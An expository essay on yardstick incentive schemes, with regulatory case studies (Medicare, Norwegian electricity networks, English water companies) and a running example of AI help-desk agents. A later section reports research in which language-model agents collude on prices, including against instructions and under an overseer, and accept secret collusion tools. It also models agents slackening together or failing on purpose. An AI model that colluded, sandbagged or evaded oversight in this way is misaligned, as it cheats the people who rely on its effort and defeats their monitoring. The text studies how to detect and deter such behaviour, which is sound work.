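Shleifer's mechanism extends to firms with different characteristics, provided the regulator can observe them. The regulator uses data from the other firms to estimate how costs depend on these characteristics, then predicts what a firm with the agent's characteristics would spend.

Suppose the peers solve 80 per cent of easy cases and 40 per cent of hard ones. An agent with 50 of each has a baseline of 60 solved cases, while one with 30 easy and 70 hard cases has a baseline of 24 + 28 = 52. Without this adjustment for difficulty, the second agent would lose 8 points every round even if it did as well as its peers on both kinds of case.

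However, every adjustment variable is a new input that the agent might influence. If the agent labels its own cases, it can call ten easy cases hard and lower its baseline by 4. A variable may be open to influence even when it is measured accurately. If an electricity network's predicted cost rises with the length of its lines, the company can raise the prediction by building more line. If the agent can influence a variable, the designer can use a value from before the scheme began or have someone else record it. If neither is possible, the designer must choose between a baseline that the agent can move and one that ignores a real difference.

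#### Leaving the agent out of the calculation

The designer also has to leave the agent out when estimating the adjustment. This is easy to overlook because a regression that includes every firm does not look like an average. In an ordinary regression, raising one firm's cost by 1 raises its own predicted cost by an amount called its leverage. The firms' leverages add up to the number of coefficients in the model. With 16 firms and 4 coefficients, the average firm has a leverage of 0.25, so it would lose a quarter of any saving because its own predicted cost would fall by that much. Unusual firms have higher leverage and would lose more.

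Refitting the model without the firm keeps the firm's own results out of its baseline. It also shows a lack of data that the full regression hides, because the prediction for an unusual firm is now extrapolated from firms that don't resemble it. Each extra adjustment makes this problem worse, since more coefficients have to be estimated from the same few peers.

#### Deciding how much weight to give the yardstick

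A designer who distrusts the yardstick can mix it with a different baseline. Mixing it with a frozen baseline doesn't weaken the incentive at all, because the agent can move neither. If the two errors are unrelated, the most accurate mix gives the yardstick a weight of

4t / (4t + 2.4 + d²)

With no permanent difference, the yardstick should get 63 per cent of the weight after one round, and the mixture then has an error variance of 1.5, lower than that of either baseline alone. With a permanent difference of 5 cases, the yardstick should get only 13 per cent after one round, rising to 59 per cent after ten as the frozen baseline goes out of date.

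Mixing the yardstick with the agent's own recent results also reduces the error for an unusual agent, but it brings back part of the ratchet. Regulators often do this anyway, because a company's recent costs reflect circumstances that no adjustment variable captures.

### Hospitals paid per diagnosis

Medicare has used a scheme of this kind since 1983. It pays hospitals a fixed price per stay based on the patient's diagnosis related group, a category of patients with similar conditions and treatments. A hospital keeps the difference if it spends less than that price and bears the loss if it spends more. Shleifer described the scheme as very similar to his own mechanism. Because the comparison includes thousands of hospitals, each has almost no influence on the average.

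Dormont (2018), in the introduction to *Competition Between Hospitals*, points out that the underlying model assumes that hospitals are alike, patients in the same group are alike, and the quality of care is fixed, so any difference in cost must come from inefficiency. But a hospital may spend more because its patients are sicker than others in the same group, or because it gives them better care. A uniform price penalises it in both cases, and it can respond by discharging patients too early or avoiding those who look expensive.

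The group is also an adjustment variable that the hospital can influence, because the hospital records the diagnosis. It can raise its payment by recording a more serious condition without treating anyone differently.

Health systems have added several corrections. The United States, England and France pay separately for some costly drugs and devices and for exceptionally long stays. The United States and England also penalise hospitals when too many patients return soon after discharge. France sets different rates for public and private hospitals, which in effect gives them separate peer groups. Bonuses for quality have had mixed results. Dormont reports that hospitals with bonuses in a US experiment improved faster at first, but had the same scores as the control group after five years. Mortality fell after one English region introduced a scheme with larger bonuses.

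A more general correction is cost sharing, where the payment is a weighted average of the fixed price and the hospital's actual cost. Many theoretical models support this when the regulator cannot observe every reason for cost differences. But the payer then also covers part of the avoidable costs. Dormont notes that the right weights also differ between models and often depend on quantities nobody can observe.

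One way around this is to offer a choice of contracts. For example, a regulator could offer a hospital either a high fixed price or a lower one plus reimbursement for part of its actual costs. If the regulator sets the terms well, a hospital with unavoidably high costs will choose partial reimbursement, and one that can keep its costs low will choose the high fixed price. The regulator then learns something about the hospital's costs that the hospital would have had no reason to report truthfully.

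### Norway's electricity networks

Norway's energy regulator, RME, sets a yearly revenue cap for each company that runs a local or regional electricity network, using a published formula that combines the company's own costs with those of its peers. *Inntektsrammer* (2025), RME's fact sheet on these caps, gives the current weights as 30 per cent for the company's own costs and 70 per cent for a cost norm. The norm is what the company's total costs would be if it operated with average efficiency. RME estimates it by comparing companies, and adjusts for differences in geography, climate and environment.

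The norm had a weight of 60 per cent until the end of 2023. RME explains that a 100 per cent weight would give companies the strongest reason to cut costs but would require almost perfect norms, and its estimates are good but not perfect.

The effect on incentives is easy to estimate for operating costs. If a company saves 1 million kroner, its cap falls by 300,000 kroner two years later. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, that reduction is worth about 271,000 kroner today, so the company keeps roughly 73 per cent of the saving. With the earlier weights, it would have kept about 64 per cent. The calculation assumes that the company's costs don't affect its own norm, but RME says only that the two are largely separate.

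In return, the company gets some protection from errors in the norm. If RME's model leaves out difficult terrain and sets the norm 10 million kroner too low, the cap is only 7 million too low. Norway gives up about a quarter of the incentive in exchange for a 30 per cent smaller error in the cap.

RME fixes the industry's total revenue in advance, so one company can earn a higher return only if others earn less. It also repeats the comparison every year, so a company whose performance stays the same will see its return fall as the others improve. Customers benefit because the industry's lower costs eventually reduce what they pay.

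RME acknowledges that, because the companies are linked in this way, an error in one company's data can change other companies' caps. It recalculates the caps two years later with all known errors corrected, then adds or subtracts the difference. A help desk would need a similar rule, because if one of ten peers mistakenly logs 50 extra solved cases, the agent's baseline rises by 5.

The method doesn't work for Statnett, which runs Norway's transmission grid and has no domestic peers. Statnett's cap has the same 30 and 70 per cent weights, but RME's *Beregning av inntektsramme for Statnett* explains that the norm starts from Statnett's own costs in earlier years. RME describes this as separating the norm from current costs in time. That delays the ratchet but doesn't remove it, since a saving today can still lower a later norm. Scotland has only one large public water company, so its regulator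 compares Scottish Water with the companies in England and Wales.

### Water companies in England and Wales

Those companies are now the main example of a yardstick under strain. Every five years their economic regulator, Ofwat, decides how much each may spend and recover from customers. It sets the allowance for operating and maintenance costs mainly by using statistical models of all the companies' past spending, and bases it on upper-quartile performance.

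The Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025), written for the UK and Welsh governments, concluded that Ofwat had relied on this approach too heavily and paid too little attention to companies' individual circumstances. Companies described a "doom loop" in which a company that performs badly gets an allowance based on better performers, can't afford the work needed to catch up, and performs badly again. The companies making this argument would benefit from larger allowances, and a badly run company would make the same complaint as an unlucky one. Still, the loop is possible in principle, because a company with old pipes and large debts may not be able to reach the efficient cost level within five years, whereas firms in Shleifer's model can always choose it.

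Ofwat lets companies claim extra money for special circumstances. These adjustments rose from less than 1 per cent of operating and maintenance allowances in the 2019 review to about 6.5 per cent in the 2024 review. Ofwat assessed a further 14 per cent of these allowances outside its main models in 2024, up from 10 per cent.

Such claims come from the agent itself, so a regulator needs some way to discourage exaggeration. Ofwat rewards or penalises companies for the quality of their business plans. In the 2024 review, Thames Water's plan asked for more money to maintain its assets, but Ofwat judged the evidence insufficient and imposed a penalty worth £141 million. Thames Water also had the worst asset health in the industry by Ofwat's measures. The Commission warned that such penalties could discourage companies from asking for money they need.

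Even if all the companies were identical, comparing them could not reveal a failing they all share. If every company spends too little on maintenance, the benchmark is too low and none stands out. The Commission heard that past underspending may have been carried forward in this way, and Ofwat added some forward-looking estimates of maintenance costs in 2024. Scotland looked instead at what it would cost to replace its water assets and found that planned investment covered only 40 per cent of what was needed. A help desk could do something equivalent by having an expert rework a sample of unsolved cases to see how many the agents could have solved.

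The Commission still considered the yardstick necessary to protect customers from monopolies. It proposed that supervisors get to know each company, and that the regulator give their evidence "broadly equal weight" with the statistical models. This would help companies that are unlike their peers. It would also give each company more influence over its own baseline, because much of what supervisors learn comes from the company. If a company exaggerated its needs by £10 million and the supervisors believed it, half of that could end up in its allowance.

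Defra's *A new vision for water* (2026), a white paper from the UK environment department, adopts the supervisory approach and proposes a single regulator for the whole industry. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it says the current model "relies too heavily on industry-wide benchmarking and economic modelling". It is less clear how the two kinds of evidence will be combined. Anglian Water, one of the regulated companies, lists the role of supervisors in price reviews among the unresolved design questions.

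In *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026), MPs on the EFRA Committee warn of "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. They want checks on the new regulator's powers and limits on staff moving between it and the companies. The committee published this in November, while it was still waiting for the government to introduce its Water Bill.

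## Keeping the peers from coordinating

A yardstick stops an agent from moving its own baseline, but agents can still lower one another's baselines by coordinating. If all eleven help-desk agents solve ten fewer cases a round, each agent's baseline falls by ten along with its results, so they all earn the same reward for less work. Shleifer, in his own paper on the mechanism, called its "susceptibility to collusive manipulation" an important limitation.

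### When slackening together pays

Let eᵢ be the number of extra cases that agent i solves by making an effort, and suppose that this effort costs it ceᵢ²/2 points. Its net reward is then

eᵢ − average effort of the others − ceᵢ²/2

One more case earns the agent a point and takes effort worth about ceᵢ points, so in a single round the agent does best with eᵢ = 1/c, whatever the others do. With c = 0.1, it solves 10 extra cases with effort worth 5 points. But if everyone does this, the yardstick also rises by 10 points, and each agent ends up with −5, compared with 0 if nobody makes an effort (plus a salary in both cases, which doesn't affect the argument).

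An agent that goes back to work while the others slacken gets 10 − 5 = 5 points that round, so slackening needs something to hold it together. Suppose the agents all make no effort until one of them does, and after that they all work at 1/c for good. The defector gains 5 points now and loses 5 in every later round. Discounted at δ per round, those losses are worth 5δ/(1 − δ) today. Defecting doesn't pay if this is at least 5, which means

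δ ≥ 1/2

The threshold doesn't depend on c or on the number of agents. With the earlier δ of 0.95, a defector would gain 5 points and lose 95. The threat is also credible, because each agent carries it out just by doing what is best for it in a single round.

Less patient agents can still sustain a partial cut in effort. If they all keep their effort at a share x of the normal level, the same calculation gives a threshold for δ of (1 − x)/2. Agents with a δ of 0.3 can't sustain zero effort but can sustain 40 per cent of normal.

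In the model, everyone notices a defection at once. If the defector goes unpunished for L rounds, the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 1/2. At a δ of 0.95, collusion is sustainable with a lag of 13 rounds but not 14.

It also leaves out luck. One agent's results vary by about 4.9 cases a round, so colleagues who can see those results would notice ten extra cases fairly easily. If colleagues see only their own baselines, a defector in a group of eleven raises each baseline by just one case, while luck typically moves it by 1.5. A larger group therefore makes defection harder to detect, even though the threshold stays the same. The model also shows only that collusion can last. Working normally in every round is an equilibrium too, so experiments are needed to find out whether agents reach the collusive one.

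### Collusion in the laboratory and on a fruit farm

Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004), in *Collusion under yardstick competition*, tested a version of Shleifer's mechanism on students in the Netherlands. Each student ran a monopoly for 50 rounds with the same partner and chose a cost level between 0 and 25. High costs brought a private benefit, which represented an easier life. In 16 pairs, each firm's price cap was the other firm's cost. In 13 pairs, the cap was the average of the two firms' costs, so a firm that cut its cost also lowered its own cap.

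| | Price cap is the other firm's cost | Price cap is the average of both costs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost without collusion | 4 | 13.1 |
| Choices at the fully collusive cost of 20 | almost 60% | about 25% |
| Average number of rounds with perfect collusion | 27.3 | 11.3 |
| Predicted welfare without collusion, as a share of the maximum | 100% | 91% |
| Actual welfare | 76% | 88% |

Leaving the firm out of its own baseline is the better design if firms act independently, but it gave the worse result in the experiment. Firms under that rule have more to lose when collusion breaks down, because competition leaves them with much less. With the experiment's parameters, the threshold δ for collusion is 0.36 under that rule and 0.47 under the average. Potters and colleagues also suggest that the rule makes signals clearer, because a firm whose cost has no effect on its own price cap can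 only be keeping that cost high to help its partner.

The students adjusted step by step rather than following the all-or-nothing threat in the model. Under the first rule, a student whose cost had been below the partner's raised it in the next round 58 per cent of the time and lowered it only 9 per cent. Collusion also weakened in the last few rounds, when the students had little future gain left to protect.

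These conditions favoured collusion, because there were only two firms, luck played no part and each firm knew exactly what the other had chosen. With more firms, the theoretical difference between the two rules shrinks, because each firm has less weight in the average. A designer with eleven agents therefore has little reason to put an agent back into its own baseline, but a designer with only two or three patient agents might have reason to do so.

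Workers can also collude out of consideration for their colleagues. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, used personnel records of fruit pickers whose employer moved them from relative pay to piece rates. Under relative pay, a picker who worked harder reduced what the others earned. Piece rates removed this effect, and the average worker's productivity rose by at least 50 per cent.

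Bandiera and colleagues attribute the difference to pickers taking some account of the harm their effort did to co-workers. The pickers held back only when they could see one another. This suggests social pressure or the expectation of a favour in return, because a pure altruist would also hold back when unseen. In the model above, an agent that counts a point lost by its peers as a third of a point of its own would work a third less than normal, enough to produce a gap of this size.

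A yardstick can also push agents to sabotage each other rather than coordinate. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, pointed out that workers can gain from sabotage when their pay depends on relative performance. Spoiling a peer's case is worth as much to an agent as solving one of its own when there is one peer, but only a tenth as much when there are ten. Larger groups therefore help here too, as does keeping peers from interfering with each other's work.

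### Copies of one model as peers

If a company runs its help desk on language models, copies of the same model have an advantage as peers. They have the same ability, so the permanent difference that makes a yardstick inaccurate should be close to zero, though copies have other problems.

Copies of the same model are likely to share errors, which a peer yardstick can't reveal, as with the water companies' maintenance. If a new refund rule confuses the model and every copy loses eight cases, the yardstick also falls by eight, so the rewards don't change.

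Copies may also make the same choice without communicating. An agent that expects every copy to do exactly what it does will conclude that their effort always cancels out its own, so working harder is a burden with no gain. Zero effort is then its best choice even in a single round, and the threshold for δ no longer matters. *Position* (2026), which argues for certifying AI agents before they make market decisions, asks whether firms' decisions can be independent if the firms delegate them to the same agent or to similarly trained ones.

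Training can have the same effect without any such reasoning. If a developer trains a model on the pooled rewards of all its copies, the yardstick parts of those rewards add up to zero whatever the copies do. Effort then only lowers the total, so training teaches the model to make none. The developer should credit each copy's actions with that copy's own reward.

Developers update copies of an agent together, so an update that improves the agent also improves its peers, and comparing the agent with them doesn't show the improvement. If the developer trains the new version on the agent's successes, those successes affect its later baselines through the peers, so the baselines are no longer independent of its behaviour.

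### Collusion among language-model agents

Most experiments so far have used simulated markets, where agents can gain by keeping prices high. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two agents sold two products and could not communicate. In a representative run, each agent left one product to the other and never returned to that market. *Position* reports that pricing agents built on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, colluded even when instructed not to.

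Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, put five sellers and five buyers in a market where the competitive price was $90. Sellers who could message each other asked for higher and more similar prices. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the confidence intervals overlap and the sellers with messages earned less in total. A prompt that threatened to decommission sellers who didn't maintain healthy margins had a clearer effect, raising the average price to $96.26. Adding an overseer who read the sellers' messages hardly changed that price.

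Agents may also keep colluding after the incentive to do so is gone. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) first rewarded pairs of agents for colluding, then stopped the reward. Collusion stayed close to the level it had reached under the reward, and even penalising it did not reliably end it. Wiping both agents' memories ended it in every case.

But high prices alone don't show that agents are enforcing a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) copies a running market, forces one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compares the rival's behaviour in the copy and the original. If both agents charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that fully matches the cut also drops to 1.63 in the next period. Even without collusion, a firm that only maximises its current profit would follow about 30 to 40 per cent of a cut. An enforced cartel requires a stronger response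 that also makes the cut unprofitable.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model separately against two scripted rivals, one that copied the model's last price and one that kept undercutting it. After either kind of training, prices and profits were practically identical, with two copies of the model charging about twice their cost and earning roughly 1.5 times the competitive profit. The difference appeared only when an agent was forced to cut its price by 10 per cent. Copies trained against the price-copying rival ignored the cut, so anyone who tried it would have gained. Those trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full, and the agent that made it lost money.

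The enforcement was fragile. It appeared in four of nine training runs, though only narrowly in two, and price cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable. When Tran and Yu trained copies only against each other, crediting each with its own profit, the model learned a fixed markup close to the competitive level.

Of nine models that set prices from a prompt without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Many of the others followed crude rules. Switching the same market to a currency in which prices were ten times as high changed how collusive most of them looked, although this should not matter to a firm that understands the market.

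This casts doubt on earlier evidence. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) regressed each agent's price on its rival's recent prices to look for rewards and punishments. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent they had told to care only about the current period, and such an agent has no reason to punish. Agents' explanations aren't reliable either, since several models wrote about price wars but never started one.

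The test would miss an agent that punishes only repeated defections. The trained models also had at most 4 billion parameters, so the results don't rule out that larger models could enforce a cartel.

### From prices to effort

Market experiments may exaggerate the risk to a yardstick, because colluding sellers take money from their customers, whereas the bonuses under a pure yardstick always add up to zero, so agents can gain as a group only by saving effort. A language model may save nothing by solving one case fewer, and then c is zero and slackening brings no benefit. The designer should therefore find out what the agent would save. Its reward might include a penalty for computing time, for instance, or it might have another task to get on with.

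If agents prefer to avoid effort, though, collusion is easier to enforce under a yardstick than in a market, because they can punish a defector just by going back to normal work. Punishment in a market can require a costly price war, and in Tran and Yu's experiments no language model learned unaided to start the one that would have deterred the undercutting rival.

Forced-deviation tests carry over well. The designer can make one agent solve more cases for several rounds and watch how the others respond. In the model above, an agent acting alone should not respond, so a consistent response is a warning sign. But a lack of response doesn't rule out a problem, because copies may slacken out of habit or make the same mistake, and the designer then loses as much output as if they had coordinated.

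### Making coordination harder

The most direct remedy is to take part of the baseline from something the group cannot influence. If that part has weight s, each member gains s points when everyone in the group solves one more case. The effort level that is best for the group then rises from zero to s times the normal level, though members can still sustain it once δ reaches 1/2. The designer can take this part of the baseline from several sources.

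One way to counter coordination is to plant an agent that always works normally. One plant among ten peers has a weight of only 0.1, so it recovers a tenth of normal effort. Giving it half the weight recovers half, but raises the variance of the yardstick's error from 2.4 to 6.7, because the yardstick then depends heavily on one agent's luck. Plants are more useful for detection. If the plant keeps solving more cases than equally able peers, those peers are probably slackening. The designer can also use the plant for the forced-deviation test. The other agents must not be able to recognise the plant, and someone has to check that it works normally. Cases held out from the whole group provide a similar check from outside.

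Peers from different developers are less likely to share errors, use similar reasoning or receive an update on the same day. But they differ in ability, so the designer has to measure and correct for permanent differences. Mixing developers also doesn't guarantee competition. In the auctions run by Agrawal and colleagues, the group that mixed GPT-4.1 and Claude-3.7-Sonnet sellers had the highest average profit of the three, though the differences were within the margin of error.

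Some models refuse to collude, but their refusal can depend on how the offer is worded. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models secret tools for cooperating with one other player and described the tools as unfair to everyone else. Ten accepted at least 98 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 always accepted secret strategic hints, but only 3 per cent of these attempted alliances formed, because it nearly always invited Claude-Sonnet-4.5, which refused. When the offer did not mention unfairness, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 accepted a secret communication channel every time and the hints about half the time.

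A designer can screen models for collusion before choosing peers. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tests how collusively models set prices and scores competence separately, so that poor pricing isn't mistaken for a preference. A good score on prices would still be only indirect evidence about whether models would coordinate on effort.

Other remedies make defection harder to notice. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of container shipping companies that publicly announced future price rises. The European Commission made them stop publishing non-binding intentions because the announcements let them signal to each other.

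At the help desk, the designer could hide individual results and delay publication. But an agent that receives its reward every round can work out its baseline from its own result, so the designer has to delay the rewards too. By the earlier formula, if δ is 0.95, the delay must be at least 14 rounds, and the agents get little feedback in the meantime. Secrecy also makes it harder for agents to spot errors in the data that determine their rewards.

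Drawing each agent's peers at random from a large pool, and keeping the draw secret, makes it difficult for agents to return a favour or punish a particular colleague. It also makes the comparison less accurate, since some of the peers will handle different cases. Random grouping doesn't stop copies of the same agent from slackening if they can do so without observing each other.

Cutting off communication may not be enough, since the two agents in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* divided the market without communicating. Wiping agents' memories between rounds would remove much of what they need to keep colluding, as *Sticky Collusion* found, but a help-desk agent would also forget what it had learned about the products.

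An absolute floor on performance limits the damage if the other measures fail. Suppose an agent solves 50 cases without effort and 60 with normal effort, and loses its bonus below 55. The group can then cut its effort by at most half. But collusion within that limit is easier to sustain because an agent gains less by defecting, and the threshold for δ falls from 1/2 to 1/4. If the floor applied every round, an honest agent would also lose its bonus through bad luck in about one round in eight, so the designer should apply it to an average over about ten rounds. Someone also has to set the floor and change it when the cases become easier or harder.

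## Freezing a baseline and committing to it

A designer who worries that peers will coordinate can set the baseline without using anyone's current results. The designer forecasts what ordinary effort would achieve, fixes the forecast before the agent acts, and does not re-estimate it from later results. The agent can then expect to keep everything it gains from an improvement, as long as it believes the designer will leave the baseline alone. However, the forecast goes out of date.

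### The procedure

1. Use only data from before the agent could have responded to the scheme. The cut-off is the day the agent could first have heard of it, which may be months before it starts. If the help desk announces a bonus in June and starts it in September, the data should end in May.
2. Fix the model and its inputs. Any input that will keep changing must come from outside the agent's reach. Name the exact data series, and say what will replace it if its publisher discontinues it.
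3. Before the first round, produce the forecast for every round, or the formula that will give it.
4. Lodge a copy with a third party, such as an auditor, or publish a cryptographic hash of it.
5. Write down what may reopen the baseline, who decides, and how they will recalculate it.

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one digit of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same string. The designer publishes the hash now and the file later, and anyone can then check that the two match. The file should include a long random number, because otherwise an agent could hash every plausible forecast from 40 to 80 cases and see which one matches the published hash. Someone should also check that the designer published only one hash, because a designer who published ten could later reveal whichever forecast suited them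 best.

A hash is useful only if the forecast has to stay secret for a while. The advantage of secrecy is that a forecast nobody has seen can't influence the outcome. But if bonuses start or stop at fixed distances from the baseline, as at CCU, the agent needs to know how far it is from the baseline, and the designer should publish the forecast itself.

The conditions for reopening the baseline should be events that the agent can't cause. For example, the help desk could agree that if the company withdraws a product, the auditor will remove that product's cases from the original data and rerun the same model, whether this raises or lowers the baseline. A clause that allows changes in "exceptional circumstances" is much weaker, because an unusually large bonus might count as exceptional.

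### The commitment problem

A hash proves that the designer has not altered the forecast, but it does not oblige the designer to keep using it. If the agent expects the designer to revise the forecast, the ratchet effect returns, as Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) showed in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*.

Suppose the help desk freezes the baseline at 60. As in the collusion example, the effort of solving e extra cases subtracts e²/20 points, so the agent does best by solving 10 more, which leaves it 5 points ahead. But it suspects that if it ever beats the baseline by more than 5 cases, the company will find the bonus embarrassing and raise the baseline to match the agent's latest result.

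If the agent solves 70 cases, it gains 5 points once. Once the baseline is 70, it can only lose 5 points a round or leave. If it stops at 65, it gains 5 − 1.25 = 3.75 points every round, which is better if the job lasts at least two rounds. The company then loses five cases a round, even though it never changed the baseline. To an outsider, the company appears to have kept its promise for years while the agent earned a steady, modest bonus.

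Even a small doubt that the company will keep the baseline frozen can remove the agent's incentive to do well. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability q that the company will adopt this round's result as the new baseline and then keep it for good. An extra case earns the agent one point now, but if the company changes the baseline, the agent loses one point in every later round, a loss worth 19 points today at the usual δ of 0.95. The expected value of the extra case is 1 − 19q, so the incentive disappears once q reaches about 5 per cent, and above that the agent gains by failing on purpose.

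*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) uses a two-period model in which the agent knows its own ability and the principal (the party that designs the scheme) updates the terms after seeing first-period performance. It proves that no first-period scheme can make every agent reveal its ability. Instead, many agents of different abilities perform identically, like the help-desk agent that stops at 65. *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect* extends this to relationships that may last indefinitely. If both sides are extremely patient and the worker is unlikely to be highly productive, the firm offers everyone the same contract and never learns how productive the worker is.

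So a designer who insists on using new information may get very little of it. If the agent's ability is fixed and the principal can commit fully, the best long-term scheme repeats the best one-period scheme, and the principal ignores everything the results reveal. Partial commitment also helps. Laffont and Tirole describe work by Baron and Besanko in which the regulator may revise its terms but must be "fair" to a firm that has promised to stay, so firms of different abilities can reveal themselves in the first period.

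To make the promise believable, the designer can write the baseline into a contract the agent can enforce and pay the largest possible bonus into an outside account at the start. The money has then already left the budget, so nobody has to find it after a good result. Capping the total bonus makes this affordable, but the agent has no reason to improve beyond the cap.

### How quickly the forecast goes out of date

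The promise gets harder to keep as the baseline becomes less accurate. With the help desk's random drift of 2 cases a round, the frozen baseline is typically off by 2√t cases after t rounds, or 6 cases after nine rounds.

The designer can slow this down by tying the baseline to an outside index. The share of cases that concern newly launched products might predict much of the change in difficulty, for instance, and the agent has no say over launches. The designer estimates the relationship from old data and freezes it. The index itself keeps moving. If it explains a share R² of the variance of the drift, the typical error is

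2 × √((1 − R²) × t)

An index that explains three quarters of the variance halves the error.

| Rounds since freezing | Typical error without an index | Typical error with the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cases | 1 case |
| 4 | 4 cases | 2 cases |
| 9 | 6 cases | 3 cases |
| 16 | 8 cases | 4 cases |
| 25 | 10 cases | 5 cases |

For any error the designer is willing to accept, the indexed baseline lasts four times as long. It also makes the promise easier to keep. After nine rounds without an index, there is about a 1 in 21 chance that drift alone has put the normal rate more than 10 cases above the baseline, in which case the company pays a large bonus for ordinary work. With the index, the chance is about 1 in 2,300.

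Extrapolating a past trend is riskier. If the designer estimates the average change per round from ten earlier rounds, any error in that estimate is multiplied by t, the number of rounds since. The error variance becomes 4t + 4t²/10, and the typical error after nine rounds is 8.3 cases instead of 6. The trend is worth including only if the normal rate moves in one direction by more than about 0.6 cases a round.

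### Medicare's ten-year benchmark

Medicare is about to try a version of this on a large scale with accountable care organisations (ACOs), which are groups of doctors, hospitals and other providers that take responsibility for what a set of patients costs Medicare. If the patients cost less than a benchmark, the ACO keeps some or all of the difference, and if they cost more, it bears some or all of the loss. The voluntary Long-term Enhanced ACO Design (LEAD) model will run from January 2027 to December 2036. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) promises "no traditional rebasing" in its *Long-term Enhanced ACO Design (LEAD) Model Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), whereas the older Shared Savings Program re-estimates its benchmarks after each five-year period.

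CMS's *Performance Year 2027 Alignment and Financial Methodology Paper* (2026), first issued in July, sets out the calculation. For ACOs that join in 2027, the base years are 2024, 2025 and 2026, and they stay the same for the whole ten years. If an ACO is new to such schemes, CMS weights these years at 10, 30 and 60 per cent, because the latest year best reflects current spending. CMS weights the years equally for an ACO with earlier experience, to reduce the penalty for having recently cut its costs.

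CMS then adjusts the base for growth in medical spending and for how sick the patients are. An example in CMS's *Long-Term Enhanced ACO Design (LEAD) Model Payment Factsheet* concerns a practice with 6,000 patients, whose past spending comes to $1,250 per patient per month for a patient of average health. CMS adds 3 per cent for growth and multiplies by 1.1 because the patients are slightly sicker than average. Over 72,000 patient-months, the benchmark is

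$1,250 × 1.03 × 1.1 × 72,000 = about $102 million

CMS also corrects some of the base data before the model starts. From 2026, Medicare pays much less for skin substitutes, a type of wound dressing, and CMS expects this to cut spending on them by about 90 per cent. It therefore leaves 65 per cent of skin-substitute spending out of the 2024 and 2025 figures. This is much safer than correcting the base later, when everyone knows which ACOs would gain.

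#### How the benchmark follows spending

Two thirds of the growth adjustment reflects actual spending growth in the ACO's region and in the country as a whole. The other third is a national forecast by CMS's actuaries, which CMS announces before each year begins.

CMS uses a forecast because if all the ACOs cut costs, observed spending grows more slowly, and so does everyone's benchmark. CMS wants benchmarks to grow faster than actual spending but more slowly than spending would have grown without any ACOs, and a forecast made in advance does not fall when the ACOs save money that year. But CMS makes a new forecast every year, so earlier savings may still affect later forecasts.

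Guardrails limit the damage if the forecast is wrong. In 2027, total benchmark growth can be at most 0.3 percentage points above observed growth or 0.2 points below it. Suppose observed growth is 3 per cent and the forecast was 6 per cent. The blend would be 4 per cent, but the guardrail reduces it to 3.3. The limits apply to cumulative growth since 2026 and widen each year until 2031, when they reach 1.5 points above and 1.0 below. According to CMS's *Alignment and Financial Methodology Office Hour* (2026), the limits widen so that the ACOs' savings have room to grow, and the lower limit is tighter to protect ACOs from a forecast that is too low.

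LEAD's benchmark is therefore a frozen base with an index attached, and the index is not fully independent of the ACO. The regional figure includes the ACO's own patients. To reduce this influence, CMS gives the national figure a weight equal to the ACO's market share. In one of CMS's examples, an ACO has 18 per cent of the patients in its region, so the regional figure gets 82 per cent of the weight. If this ACO saves $1 million and its patients cost about as much as their neighbours, its benchmark falls by roughly

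$1 million × 0.18 × 0.82 × 2/3 = $98,000

If a guardrail applies, the benchmark follows observed growth at a fixed distance, and the loss rises to about $148,000. Both losses are much smaller than those under the ratchets described earlier. The saving also lowers the benchmark only in the year the ACO makes it.

#### What the ACOs can still influence

The most obvious weakness is the use of 2026 as a base year. CMS announced LEAD in December 2025, before the start of the year that has the most weight for a new ACO. The practice in the factsheet could have spent an extra $1 per patient per month in 2026, or $72,000 in total. With 2026 weighted at 60 per cent and growth of 3 per cent, this would raise its 2027 benchmark by about $44,500. Under the option to keep 60 per cent of its savings, it would receive about $26,700 more, and at least as much in each of the following nine years if spending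 does not fall. Medicare would also have paid for most of the extra care.

The temptation is weaker for an ACO that was already in an older programme. The weight of 2026 is only one third, and overspending would have reduced the ACO's bonus for that year. LEAD can also add half of an ACO's average savings over the three base years to its benchmark, and overspending reduces this addition. After that reduction, an extra dollar spent in 2026 raises each later benchmark by only about 17 cents. CMS could have removed this incentive for every ACO by ending the base period in 2025, but the benchmarks would then have started from older data.

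An ACO can also change its list of participating practices. The base years stay fixed, but every year CMS recalculates base-year spending for the practices on the current list. By 2035, an ACO will be able to see which practices have become cheaper relative to their 2024–26 spending, add those, and drop the ones that have become more expensive. Suppose practices' costs drift away from their adjusted base by a random amount that is typically 2 per cent after one year and 6 per cent after nine. After nine years, an ACO that included only the half with favourable drift would appear to save about 4.8 per cent without treating anyone differently. CMS makes this harder by requiring an ACO to include every clinician who bills under a practice's tax number. ACO REACH, an earlier model, let ACOs choose individual clinicians, according to CMS's *ACO Comparison*.

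An ACO can also raise its benchmark by recording more diagnoses, because CMS uses the diagnoses doctors record to measure how sick patients are. CMS lets the average risk score rise or fall from its 2026 level by at most 3 per cent for most patients and 4 per cent for a group with especially high needs. For the practice with the $102 million benchmark, a 3 per cent rise would still be worth about $3 million a year.

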